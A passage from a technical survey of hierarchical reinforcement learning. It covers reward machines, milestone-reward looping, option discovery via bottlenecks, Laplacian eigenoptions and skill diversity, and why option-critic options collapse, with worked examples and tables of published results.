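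These experiments separate the effect of the designer's knowledge from that of the hierarchy much better than the comparisons for Taxi and h-DQN do. A flat agent that made full use of the machine got most of the benefit on most tasks. Adding the hierarchy sped up early learning, and the hierarchical agent clearly beat the flat one where the subgoals lay directly on the way to the goal.

### How a written subgoal changes the task

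If the agent can collect a milestone reward repeatedly, it may do best never to finish the task, like the robot that steps on and off the landing forever. The condition for this is easy to work out. Suppose an agent has just reached a ladder. It can finish the task in T more steps for a reward of R, or first make a round trip of L steps that ends at the same ladder and earns m again. Finishing at once is worth γᵀR. Making the trip first is worth γᴸm + γᴸγᵀR. The trip therefore pays if

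γᴸm > (1 − γᴸ)γᵀR

With γ = 0.99 and a final reward of 1 that is 100 steps away, a 20-step round trip to collect the milestone reward m again increases the discounted return whenever m is above about 0.08. If the final reward is 400 steps away, the threshold falls to 0.004. A small repeatable reward can therefore do damage in long tasks, which are also where milestones are most useful. The agent faces the same choice after every trip, so if one trip increases the return and there is no time limit, it never finishes the task.

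If the milestone reward m is given only the first time a milestone is collected, another trip only delays the final reward. The agent has to know which milestones it has already collected, since returning to the same ladder earns nothing. A reward machine can keep this record in its current stage.

The potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues also remove the incentive to loop. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate the potentials automatically from the machine. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before the agent has the coffee, −1 afterwards and 0 at the end. The agent gains nothing by wandering without coffee. Each step of wandering earns an added 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09, so wandering forever earns a discounted total of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9, the same as the added rewards for fetching and delivering the coffee.

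Learning can still go wrong. Stepping on a decoration before getting the coffee earns the whole 0.9 at once, because the potential jumps to 0 when the task ends. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) works out a similar case on a grid with lava. Halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava earns an added reward of 0.5, while a step towards the goal earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and succeeding differ only in the task reward, which the agent hasn't yet found early in a sparse task.

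Written subgoals can also force an order that rules out a better route. An earlier system for a Minecraft-like grid defined making a bridge as "get iron, get wood, use factory", so an agent standing next to the wood had to fetch the iron first. Toro Icarte and colleagues removed such unnecessary constraints, but this requires a larger machine, because it has to record which items the agent already has. If n items can be collected in any order, the machine has to track 2ⁿ combinations.

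In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that has the key can lose a life on purpose and reappear at the starting position, which saves the walk back. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* blocked this shortcut by allowing only one life per episode, so the agent had to follow the designer's route.

Finally, a detector can register a subgoal as reached when it hasn't been. The same paper counts a subgoal as reached when at least 30% of the pixels in a small box on the screen have changed, so anything else that changed those pixels would also count. In one version of Dilokthanakul and colleagues' agent, which earned rewards for pixel changes, the worker moved the explorer to the chosen patch of the screen and made it jump around there.

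End conditions can cause similar trouble. Dietterich describes a robot that must go from the left room to a goal in the right room. If the designer counts the right-room subtask as a success when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room, the worker will often take the nearest door. The manager then sends it back in, and the two subtasks can alternate forever.

### Giving both agents the same help

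Using a designer's knowledge is reasonable, since someone has to write the reward function anyway, and Toro Icarte and colleagues see little reason to hide its structure from the agent. Writing subgoals can also take little effort. In Montezuma's Revenge, the expert has to supply the sequence and some simple detectors only once, and needn't be able to play the game. An engineer can read a reward machine before training starts and check, for example, that breaking a decoration ends the task. Klissarov and colleagues say that people can follow and correct an agent more easily when its decisions are subgoals like "reach the stairs" than when they are forces on its joints. They also warn, citing a 2008 study by Jong and others, that dividing a task in a way that suits it badly can slow learning or exclude the best policy.

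Comparisons should separate what the learning algorithm contributes from what the designer knew. For h-DQN, a fair comparison would give a flat agent the object positions and the object rewards. Each object's reward would have to be given only once, because otherwise the flat agent could do best by going back and forth between two ladders. The h-DQN manager doesn't have this incentive because it learns only from the game score. The flat agent should also get as many training steps as both phases of h-DQN combined, and as much tuning. Removing one kind of help at a time would then show how much each contributes, as Dietterich did with the hints about what to ignore.

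*Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023) comes close to this standard. Its manager gives an instruction every 8 steps to a worker that has already learned from human demonstrations. The flat agent had all the same data. It learned from the task reward, and also by imitating the human players' actions and predicting the instructions that people had given them. It learned the simpler tasks more slowly than the hierarchical agent and failed on the harder ones, which the hierarchical agent learned.

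## Finding useful options without being told, 2001 to 2026

An agent without a designer's list of subgoals has to work out which multi-step behaviours, or options, are worth learning. In a sparse-reward task, options learned from the task reward can't help the agent find its first reward. Most methods that don't use the task reward look for options that lead to narrow passages, carry the agent far across the map, or are easy to tell apart.

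### Doorways and other bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a small set of states that an agent must pass through to get from one large region to another, such as a doorway. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, looked for states that appear on successful runs but not on failed ones. Klissarov and colleagues write the score of a state s, its diverse density, as

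DD(s) = ∏ P(s in run) × ∏ (1 − P(s in run))

The first product covers the successful runs and the second covers the failed ones. P is the share of a run's steps that the agent spent in s. A state scores zero if even one successful run missed it, and it scores low if the failed runs visited it often, as with the starting position. The agent then learns an option for each state that scores above a threshold.

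An office robot could find the double doors this way, but only after it had reached the loading bay several times. The method can speed up later learning, but it can't help the agent find its first reward.

Later methods don't need the agent to succeed at the task first. They treat each state as a point in a graph and each possible move as a link. Q-Cut (Menache and others, 2002) builds a graph of everything the agent has seen and splits it at its weakest links. *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2005) instead splits small graphs, each built from at most the last 500 moves, so the computation per split doesn't grow with the size of the environment. This can also reveal a shortcut between two distant cells of an open grid, which no split of the whole grid would isolate.

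Their method, L-Cut, looks for two blocks of states, A and B, that minimise

NCut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(B, A)/vol(B)

Here cut(A, B) is the number of moves from A to B, and vol(A) is the number of all moves that started in A, so the first fraction estimates the chance of leaving A in one step. If the agent made 250 moves from each of two rooms and crossed the doorway three times in each direction, the total is 3/250 + 3/250 = 0.024. L-Cut considers only splits with a total below 0.05. A short random walk can split into two clumps by chance, so L-Cut accepts a state as a subgoal only if the state has appeared in more than 10 graphs and was at the split in more than a quarter of them.

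In a two-room grid, L-Cut found exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials. It was the doorway in 34 trials and a cell next to it in the other 16. The agent learned the task much faster than flat Q-learning, even though it started with no options and had to discover them as it learned. Options for randomly chosen states did not help, so the choice of subgoal mattered. In Dietterich's Taxi task, 93% of the subgoals L-Cut found amounted to reaching the passenger or picking the passenger up, which is close to a subtask that Dietterich had written by hand.

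An agent usually has to cross a bottleneck to find it. L-Cut can identify the doorway only from stretches of experience that include both rooms, and its thresholds require at least three of them. The resulting option makes later crossings easy but doesn't help with the first. In Montezuma's Revenge, where picking up the key is a bottleneck, an agent that moves at random would have to get the key several times before it could learn an option for getting it.

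Repeated discovery makes this less of a problem when there are many bottlenecks in a row. Once the agent has an option for reaching the first doorway, it can search for the second from there. The search times for the separate stretches then add rather than multiply, as with subgoals in the combination lock.

### Options that follow the shape of the map

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, derived options from the whole map, whether or not it has bottlenecks. Take a corridor of five cells in a row. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for every pair of neighbouring cells and 0 elsewhere. The matrix D has each cell's number of neighbours on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A:

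```
 1  -1   0   0   0
-1   2  -1   0   0
 0  -1   2  -1   0
 0   0  -1   2  -1
 0   0   0  -1   1
```

Suppose every cell has a number. Multiplying the list of numbers by L gives, for each cell, the sum of the differences between its number and those of its neighbours. An eigenvector is a list that this operation only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. A small eigenvalue means that neighbouring cells have similar numbers, so the list is smooth. These are the three smoothest eigenvectors of the corridor:

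| Eigenvalue | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.38 | −0.95 | −0.59 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 1.38 | 0.81 | −0.31 | −1 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

The constant eigenvector has the same value everywhere, so it can't guide the agent. The next one rises from one end of the corridor to the other, and the one after that is high at both ends and low in the middle.

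An eigenoption moves toward states where an eigenvector e has higher values. Its policy learns from the reward e(s′) − e(s) for each move from s to s′. With the eigenvector for eigenvalue 0.38, the four steps from cell 1 to cell 5 earn 0.36, 0.59, 0.59 and 0.36. At cell 5 any further move would earn a negative reward, so the option stops. Reversing the signs gives another valid eigenvector, whose option leads to cell 1. The eigenvector for eigenvalue 1.38 gives one option that goes to the nearest end and another that goes to the middle, and these trips are shorter.

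While learning an eigenoption, the agent gets a positive or negative reward, computed entirely from the map, at almost every step, so this learning is not itself a sparse-reward problem. As with the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues, the rewards around any loop add up to zero, and Machado and colleagues proved that every eigenoption stops somewhere. In the main experiments, the agent had the complete map before it discovered any options, so the results don't include the exploration needed to build it.

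Machado and colleagues measured exploration by diffusion time, the average number of random decisions needed to get from one state to another. In Four Rooms, options that led only to doorways increased diffusion time because the agent kept moving from room to room and rarely took enough single steps in a row to reach a corner. Sutton and colleagues had found that doorway options sped up learning, but none of their experiments placed the agent's goal in a corner.

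Adding only a few eigenoptions also lengthened diffusion time, and in some cases Q-learning agents with them collected less reward than agents without options. These agents chose at random among the four basic moves and all available options. With four options, the chance of choosing five basic moves in a row is 1 in 32, and a single long option can undo dozens of moves. Additional options helped because they ended in more varied places, and the best results came with 64.

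Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, aimed directly at the time an agent needs to find an unknown reward. The expected cover time is the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every state. For n states it is at most about

n² ln n / λ₂

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a rescaled Laplacian. The method takes the eigenvector for λ₂ and creates options that connect its lowest and highest states in both directions. It adds this connection to the graph as a new link, recalculates the eigenvector and repeats.

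In the five-cell corridor, the new link joins the two ends into a ring. A random walk starting from one end then needs 10 steps on average to visit every cell, compared with 16 before, if using the option counts as one step. In Four Rooms, eight of these covering options reduced the expected cover time from 1,095 steps to 672. Eigenoptions reduced it to 696 when each could start in only one state. The guarantee applies only to the upper bound on cover time, and adding a link can lengthen the actual cover time.

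Normal eigenoptions can start almost anywhere, while a covering option can start in only one state, and an agent in that state still has to happen to choose it. This difference mattered when *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) compared the two methods on ten tasks in Four Rooms. As few as four eigenoptions sped up Q-learning, but covering options gave no improvement on any task. The four eigenoptions probably did no harm because the agent acted at random in only 5% of its decisions.

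The same paper tested an agent that had to estimate the map from its own experience. Eigenoptions still worked, but covering options greatly lengthened the average diffusion time. The agent rarely used its new options, so its estimate of the map barely changed and it kept discovering similar ones.

The paper's own method, covering eigenoptions, builds the map and the options together. The agent explores for 100 steps, then updates its successor representation, an estimate of how often it will visit each state from every other state. The eigenvectors of this estimate match those of the Laplacian. The agent uses one of them to create an eigenoption that leads towards places it has rarely visited, then explores again, choosing an option instead of a basic move 5% of the time. In one run, the first option led close to a doorway, and random steps from there took the agent into the next room. The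 agent could then use what it had seen there to create the next option.

In Four Rooms, an agent with covering eigenoptions visited every state after 2,301 steps on average, compared with 27,032 for an agent that moved at random. The count includes the steps used to discover the options but not the computation, which took 1,000 passes through the stored data for each new option. The agent still crosses each doorway by luck the first time, but its options take it close to the edge of the known area, where it is more likely to do so.

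Large environments have too many states for an explicit matrix, so newer methods train neural networks to approximate the eigenvectors. *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration* (2023) found that covering eigenoptions helped agents collect reward sooner, even counting the initial time spent discovering the options. Klissarov and colleagues report that options from such networks have also worked in continuous control, 3D navigation and Atari games. Most of the training methods assume that the agent can sample evenly from all states, which it can't do before it has explored. The usual solution is again to expand the known area step by step.

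Two recent methods add information that the Laplacian leaves out. Klissarov and colleagues describe work by Theophilou and Şimşek (2025), who added visit counts to the Laplacian and got better exploration in small environments, including ones where some moves can't be reversed. Tse and others (2025) used a representation that also takes rewards into account, and its options behave differently near regions with negative reward, whereas ordinary eigenoptions ignore such penalties.

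### Skills that are easy to tell apart

Another family of methods trains a set of skills by rewarding each for being recognisable. Well-known examples are Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), from 2016, and *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN), from 2018. The agent picks a skill label z at random and follows a policy that takes z as an input. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess z from the states the agent reaches. The aim is to maximise the mutual information between states and skills:

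I(s; z) = H(z) − H(z | s)

H(z) is the uncertainty about which skill is running, and H(z | s) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the state. In VIC, s is the state where the skill ends. In DIAYN, it is any state along the way, and each step earns

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and p is the probability of picking that label in the first place. The signal requires no task reward and no map.

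This reward also doesn't require the agent to go anywhere. Suppose the office robot has eight equally likely skills. If the discriminator always assigns probability 1 to the correct skill, the robot earns the maximum reward of log₂ 8 = 3 bits per step. It could do this by going to eight different rooms, or by staying at the desk and holding its arm at eight slightly different angles.

DIAYN's reward can even favour the arm. If all eight trips start with the same 50 steps along a corridor, the discriminator cannot tell them apart there, so those steps earn nothing. Over 200 steps, the trips earn an average of at most 2.25 bits per step, while the arm positions earn close to 3. DIAYN also rewards random actions, which should push the angles further apart, because a shaky arm makes similar angles hard to distinguish. But the robot can still spread out its arm positions without leaving the desk.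 Klissarov and colleagues note that skills learned this way tend to cover only a small area. The discriminator's predictions are also uncertain in unfamiliar states, so entering them lowers the reward, and some later methods add a bonus to compensate.

Distance-based methods reward the size of the difference as well. Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), from 2022, and METRA, from 2024, learn a function φ that turns each state into a short list of numbers. Each skill z is a direction in that space, and the reward is the progress made in that direction:

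r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

METRA limits the change in φ to a length of 1 per time step. If z also has length 1, the agent can earn at most 2 by reaching an arm position two steps away, but up to 400 by reaching a destination 400 steps away. LSD instead limits the change in φ between two states to the distance between their descriptions, so its results depend on the units the designer uses for position and joint angles.

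The reward has the same form as an eigenoption's, with φ · z in place of e. It removes the incentive to settle for tiny differences, but it still doesn't depend on the task. A 400-step trip across the car park could earn as much as a trip to the loading bay.

Skills can also be distinct but hard to combine. Sharma and others found that DIAYN sometimes produced skills with unpredictable effects, which makes them difficult to run one after another. Their 2020 method, DADS, rewards skills whose outcomes differ from each other but are predictable once the skill is known. The agent also learns a model of those outcomes, which it can use to plan sequences of skills for a new task.

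### When discovery pays for itself

Klissarov and colleagues argue that the central question is how long it takes for the benefits of discovered options to outweigh the effort of finding them. If discovery takes 100,000 steps and the options then save 20,000 steps on each task, the savings equal the discovery steps after five tasks. Options based on the map or on skill diversity can be reused when the reward changes. Klissarov and colleagues cite experiments in which Laplacian-based options helped even when the layout also changed.

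Discovery can also help on a single task if a flat agent would rarely find the reward. In one large maze, Jinnai and colleagues' agent created covering options while it was learning and reliably reached the goal, whereas the flat agent never found it. But some of the benefit of longer behaviours doesn't require discovery. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* cites a method that repeats a random action for a random number of steps, which has done very well on Atari games. A flat agent that explores this way is a stronger baseline than one that chooses every step separately.

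Cho and Tran (2026), in *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments*, use a hierarchical agent as a baseline. They argue that training Laplacian-based subpolicies in advance wastes experience and that long actions prevent fine control. Their method instead copies one flat policy several times and trains each copy for a few updates on a different Laplacian-based reward. It then measures how much task reward the copies earn and works backwards through their updates to improve the original policy. The method performed better than the baselines and needed less experience in both grid-like and continuous environments.

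Their objection about fine control doesn't apply to every use of options. In the Q-learning experiments with eigenoptions, the agents used options only to gather experience and learned values for the basic actions, so the options didn't limit the final policy. Cho and Tran's method also has drawbacks, since it needs a set of exploration rewards to start with and must gather new experience for every copy. But its results suggest that Laplacian-based rewards can guide exploration without the agent keeping a set of options.

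## Options that shrink to one step or never stop, 2017 to 2026

Methods that look for bottlenecks or try to cover the map evaluate options by a criterion other than the task reward. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced option-critic, which instead uses the task reward to learn what each option does and when it stops, while the manager learns to choose among the options. The designer specifies only the number of options, and any option can start in any state. Many researchers have built on the method, but its options tend to shrink until each one lasts a single step.

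### Learning what to do and when to stop

Suppose an agent is running option o when it arrives in state s′. With probability β(s′, o) the option stops and the manager picks again, possibly choosing the same option. Otherwise the option continues. The value of being in this position is

U(s′, o) = (1 − β(s′, o)) Q(s′, o) + β(s′, o) V(s′)

Q(s′, o) is the value of continuing with o, and V(s′) is the value of letting the manager choose afresh.

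Option-critic adjusts its options in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected return. This direction is the gradient. For the parameters θ of the option policies, the gradient is

Σ μ(s, o) Σ ∂π(a | s, o)/∂θ × Q(s, o, a)

The first sum runs over states and options, and the second over basic actions. The weight μ(s, o) is larger for state-option pairs that occur often and early. In words, each option should become more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. Q(s, o, a) includes reward that arrives after the option ends, so an option can learn to leave the agent in a good position to earn later reward, which training an option only to reach a subgoal does not encourage.

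For the parameters ϑ of the termination functions, the gradient is

−Σ μ(s′, o) ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ × A(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

The advantage A is what the agent gains by continuing the current option instead of choosing again. Because of the minus sign, a positive advantage lowers the probability of stopping and a negative one raises it. This follows from the formula for U, where increasing β slightly changes the value by V − Q times the increase.

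In Four Rooms, Bacon and colleagues placed the goal in a doorway and moved it after 1,000 episodes. Option-critic learned the first task about as fast as flat agents and recovered faster after the move. Its options were more likely to stop near doorways, although nobody had marked these as subgoals. An agent with eight options scored higher than the original DQN on three of four Atari games.

### Why options shrink

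If the manager always picks the option with the highest value, V(s′) is the value of that option. The current option's advantage is then zero if that option is the best one and negative otherwise. An advantage of zero leaves the probability of stopping unchanged and a negative one raises it, so the probability never falls.

For example, the office robot might be in a corridor with two options worth 0.50 and 0.48. While it runs the second, the advantage is −0.02 and that option becomes more likely to stop there. The first option avoids this only while its estimate is the higher of the two. If noise briefly lowers that estimate to 0.47, the first option also becomes more likely to stop, and it remains so after the estimate recovers. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *The Termination Critic*, attribute the collapse partly to this effect, because another option often looks better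 at some point during learning.

If the manager sometimes picks at random, V is slightly below the value of the best option, which gives that option a small positive advantage. Options can still shrink to one step. In *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) found that without a correction, the probability of stopping in their Atari agents quickly rose to 100%. Bacon and colleagues had expected options to shrink, since an agent can in theory solve any task with basic actions alone. Maximizing the return therefore does not favor longer options.

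Once every option stops after one step, the manager picks an option before every action. The probability of each action is then the average of its probabilities under the different options, weighted by how likely the manager is to pick each option. A flat agent could behave the same way, and the manager makes as many decisions as a flat agent would.

### When one option runs the whole task

As a remedy, Bacon and colleagues added 0.01 to every advantage. The best option then has an advantage of 0.01 instead of zero, so it becomes less likely to stop. An option becomes more likely to stop only if it is worse than the best one by more than 0.01.

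If the margin is larger than every difference between the options, they all become less likely to stop in every state. The first option the manager picks then runs until the episode ends. This is also a flat agent, because one policy chooses all the actions and the manager makes only one decision.

Sparse rewards make it hard to find a suitable margin, because values shrink with distance from the goal. Suppose the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99 per step and the margin is 0.01. If the goal is 20 steps away, an option that would waste two steps is bad enough to stop. If the goal is 400 steps away, an option has to waste more than 80 steps before the difference in value exceeds the margin. If all values start at zero, they stay there until the agent finds a reward. Until then, only the margin affects when options stop, and it makes every option less likely to stop wherever the agent goes.

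Johnson and Weitzenfeld (2025), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots*, varied the margin for a simulated robot in a maze with four rooms. The robot received a reward at the goal, a large penalty for hitting a wall and a small penalty for every other step. They ran each setting five times, for up to 500,000 steps:

| Margin | Average option length | Steps until learning levelled off | Shortest path found |
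|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 91,826 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 112,610 | 32.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 239,665 | 33.8 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | limit reached | 50.4 |

The agent whose options had collapsed to single steps learned fastest. With a margin of 0.08, one option covered most of the route, and the route was much longer.

### Charging for each switch

Harb and colleagues gave the margin a justification. Choosing an option takes computation, while following one is cheap, so they charged the agent a deliberation cost η whenever an option stopped. The termination gradient becomes

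−Σ μ(s′, o) ∂β(s′, o)/∂ϑ × (A(s′, o) + η)

A longer option spreads the cost over more steps. If an option continues with probability κ after each step, its average cost per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, the average cost per step is η for an option that always stops after one step and about 0.11η for one that lasts ten steps on average.

In the Atari game Amidar, where the player moves along a grid of paths, the cost produced options that lasted for long stretches and stopped at intersections. A cost of 0.02, counting only the immediate charge, also raised the scores on all four games that Harb and colleagues tested:

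| Game | No cost | Cost of 0.02 | Cost of 0.03 | Flat agent (A3C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 | 854 | 284 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 5,400 | 3,000 | 6,723 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 | 363 | 552 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 | 13,490 | 28,766 |

The comparison with the flat agent is only rough because its scores come from a different test procedure. Still, the flat agent scored higher on three of the four games, and the cost mainly recovered points that option-critic had lost on Asterix and Hero. Raising the cost slightly also removed part of the gain. Harb and colleagues explain that a cost's effect depends on its size relative to the values in the game, so a cost that suits one game may be far too small or too large for another.

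Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, tried deliberation costs on simulated walking and hopping robots with two options each. The robots learned faster than flat agents on most tasks, but performance didn't rise steadily with the cost, so Klissarov and colleagues suggested learning the cost instead of fixing it. On the standard tasks, the robots used one option only to gain momentum at the start of an episode, which is close to having a single option. On a modified task in which a hopping robot had to get past blocks of ice, both options were useful, and only agents with options learned to do it.

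### Ending in a predictable place

Harutyunyan and colleagues removed the task reward from the stopping rule altogether. In their method, the termination critic, the option policies still learn from the task reward, but each termination function learns to make the option's final state predictable. It minimises the entropy

H = −Σ P(x | o) log P(x | o)

where P(x | o) is the probability that option o ends in state x, taken over all the states in which the option starts. If an option can start in any of 25 cells and stops after one step, it may end in about 25 different cells, which gives an entropy of about 4.6 bits. If it ends at one of two doorways with equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it always ends at the same doorway, the entropy is zero. Single-step options therefore score badly unless they all start close together.

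To follow this objective, the agent learns a model of where each option will end from any state. It then raises the probability of stopping in states where the option is already likely to end, and lowers it in states from which the option could still reach one of those likely endpoints.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared the termination critic with option-critic plus a deliberation cost in Four Rooms, with a goal that moved every 20 episodes. The deliberation cost tended to produce options that either always stopped or never did, whereas the termination critic's options mostly stopped in small, distinct regions. The termination critic also learned faster. In a separate planning test, averaged over all possible goals, sets of options with more predictable endings generally led to good plans in fewer sweeps. The collapsed options from option-critic were hardly better than basic actions.

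The objective doesn't measure whether the final state is useful. An option that always ends in the same state has an entropy of zero, whichever state that is, and in practice the method favours states that the agent visits often. Two options can also end in the same place. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) addresses this by rewarding diversity, using an estimate of which option was running given where it started and ended. The entropy objective also doesn't fully rule out options that never stop, since it only makes sense for options that do. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see this in their experiments, but they had no general way to prevent it.

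### A cost that depends on the alternatives

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, kept the deliberation cost but let it vary with the state and the current option. Their target for the cost is the current option's lead over the best alternative:

y(s, o) = max { 0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′) }

The inner maximum runs over all options o′ other than o. The probability of stopping now depends on C + γA, where C is the learned cost. In the corridor with options worth 0.50 and 0.48, the better option has a cost of 0.02 and an advantage of zero, so it becomes less likely to stop. The worse option has no cost and an advantage of −0.02, so it becomes more likely to stop. These effects reverse if the estimates later change order, whereas in the original method a rise in the probability of stopping was permanent.

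It might seem simpler to let the agent learn whatever cost gives the highest return. But the return after costs is

(return from rewards) − E [ Σ γᵗ β C ]

If the agent's behaviour is held fixed, raising the cost adds no reward and only increases the amount subtracted, so learning drives the cost to zero and the options can collapse again. Ammoura and colleagues therefore train the cost separately to match the target y.

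They tested the method on Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles to a goal. After 250 episodes they moved the goal. Over the next ten episodes, the new method succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for a cost that depends on how long the option has run. Across the ten runs, the standard deviation was 27 points for the new method and 38 for the fixed cost, so the new method's lead over the fixed cost is only a little over two standard errors. All three methods recovered in every run when they used the same discount factor.

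The fixed cost may also have been a weak baseline. It was 0.02, in a game that deducts 1 or 5 points per step and awards 10,000 at the goal. Ammoura and colleagues chose the fixed costs that performed best overall, but by Harb and colleagues' reasoning, one this small would have little effect. The Pinball comparison included neither plain option-critic nor a flat agent.

Their Four Rooms results show that longer options are not necessarily better:

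| Method | Average option length | Steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain option-critic | 1.5 | 26.6 |
| Fixed cost of 0.01 | 2.3 | 30.2 |
| Cost based on duration | 27.3 | 68.7 |
| Opportunity cost | 3.0 | 19.1 |

When values are accurate and the manager always picks the best option, the opportunity-cost rule keeps the best option running and stops any other. An agent that chose again at every step would then follow the same options. Any benefit of the rule must therefore come from its effect on learning or its effect when values are inaccurate.

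### Why more options helped

Option-critic reaches the goal in Four Rooms faster when it has more options, which looks like evidence for multi-step behaviour. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) tested this by forcing every option to stop after every step, while still letting the manager choose among several policies.

They kept the original learning settings and trained 350 agents for each condition. They then froze the agents, turned off extra random actions within the options, and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, up to a limit of 1,000. The table averages over five levels of randomness in the agent's movement. In the "step penalty" columns, the agent received −1 at every step, and in the sparse-reward columns, it received 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere.

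| Options | Step penalty, learned stopping | Step penalty, stopping every step | Sparse reward, original exploration | Sparse reward, exploration restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

The first two columns are almost identical, so the gain from extra options did not depend on options lasting longer than one step. Liu and Jing compared the two stopping rules under the sparse reward, using the agents' performance late in training. Learned stopping was 12% to 24% better with two options, about equal with four, and 11% to 37% worse with eight.

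Liu and Jing also proved why a stopping rule trained on return should add little. If the manager and the stopping rule use the same values, the current option can never have a higher value than the manager's best choice. The rule therefore stops at every step, which is the same as having no learned rule. If the manager explores but the stopping rule doesn't account for this, the rule can block exploration. Suppose a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 and a bad option always gives 0.5. If the good option happens to give nothing on its first two trials, its estimated value is zero. The manager may select it again to explore, but the stopping rule keeps the bad option running forever because its estimate is higher. Liu and Jing also give an example in which blocking exploration helps, because the current option is already the best one.

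More options helped because individual options learned badly. In the original settings, the policy inside an option is sensitive to very small differences in value. If four actions are equally likely and the agent estimates that one is better than average by 0.008, a single update raises that action's probability from 25% to 71%. A difference of 0.032 raises it to 99.9%. Early in a sparse-reward task, such differences come from value estimates that are mostly wrong, so the choice is close to arbitrary. After that, the agent almost never tries the other actions, and the updates for the chosen action shrink to almost nothing.

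Liu and Jing call an option "necrotic" in a state where it has locked onto a wrong action. With the step penalty and the most frequent random jumps, a typical option was necrotic in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of states in which every option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. It would have fallen to 1.5% if the options had failed independently. With eight options, the manager still picked a necrotic one in 43% of states even though a usable one was available.

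To repair the options, Liu and Jing copied each agent halfway through training. The original continued as before, while the copy took a random action 10% of the time. They tested both without the random actions. With one option, the expected number of steps fell from 306.7 to 55.4, and all 350 agents improved. An agent with one option is flat, so a flat agent trained with random actions did about as well as the original agent with eight options. With the step penalty, agents trained with random actions needed 36.5 steps with one option and 85.0 with eight, so adding options made the agent worse once the individual options worked.

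These results come from Four Rooms and two continuous versions of the same floor plan. In the continuous versions, where the agents used neural networks, exploration again greatly improved agents with one option, but the comparison of stopping rules was inconclusive. The extreme sensitivity comes from the original settings for the grid. Bacon and colleagues' Atari agents already had a term that discouraged their policies from becoming deterministic. The test for necrosis requires knowing the right actions in every state. The floor plan is small enough for a flat agent to find the goal by ordinary exploration, so the experiments don't show whether long options help when a flat agent can't find it that way.

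One experiment by Johnson and Weitzenfeld gives some evidence that learned stopping helps. Options that learned when to stop converged in 118,490 steps, compared with 172,864 for options that stopped at every step. However, what appears to be the same standard agent took between 112,610 and 175,056 steps across their four experiments, so the advantage of learned stopping could be smaller than the variation between experiments. Options that had shrunk to one step on their own also needed only 91,826 steps.

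### Whether long options are worth forcing

If the only aim is to maximise return on one task, there is little reason to force options to last. Doing so led to longer routes in both Johnson and Weitzenfeld's maze and Ammoura and colleagues' Four Rooms tests. Longer options also do not necessarily carry reward back faster. Tabular option-critic updates its values after every basic action, so a reward spreads back one step at a time, however long the options are.

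The argument for long options is that they help in ways the return on the current task doesn't measure, such as reaching distant places while exploring or planning for new goals. An agent can pursue these benefits without using return to learn when to stop an option, as with the termination critic. Some of the Laplacian-based methods that Klissarov and colleagues survey are simpler and give each option a fixed probability of stopping at every step.

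A deliberation cost makes most sense when switching options uses real time or resources. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applied one to a language model in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. If the experts don't all fit in a graphics processor's memory, loading new ones when the selection changes takes time. Shen and Henderson treated each set of loaded experts as an option and penalized every change. This cut the rate of switching from over 50% of steps to below 5%, and the model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy. Keeping half of the experts loaded would reduce the memory needed by about 37%, so an engineer can weigh the lost accuracy against the memory saved.

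## Two levels that learn at once: outdated experience and its corrections, 2017 to 2026

Option-critic trains its options on the task reward, which does little to make them last. In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, the manager instead sets a target every c steps, and the worker earns more reward the closer it gets to that target. This resembles Dayan and Hinton's feudal design but uses neural networks instead of tables. Both levels usually learn at the same time, so the manager learns from experience with a worker that keeps changing.

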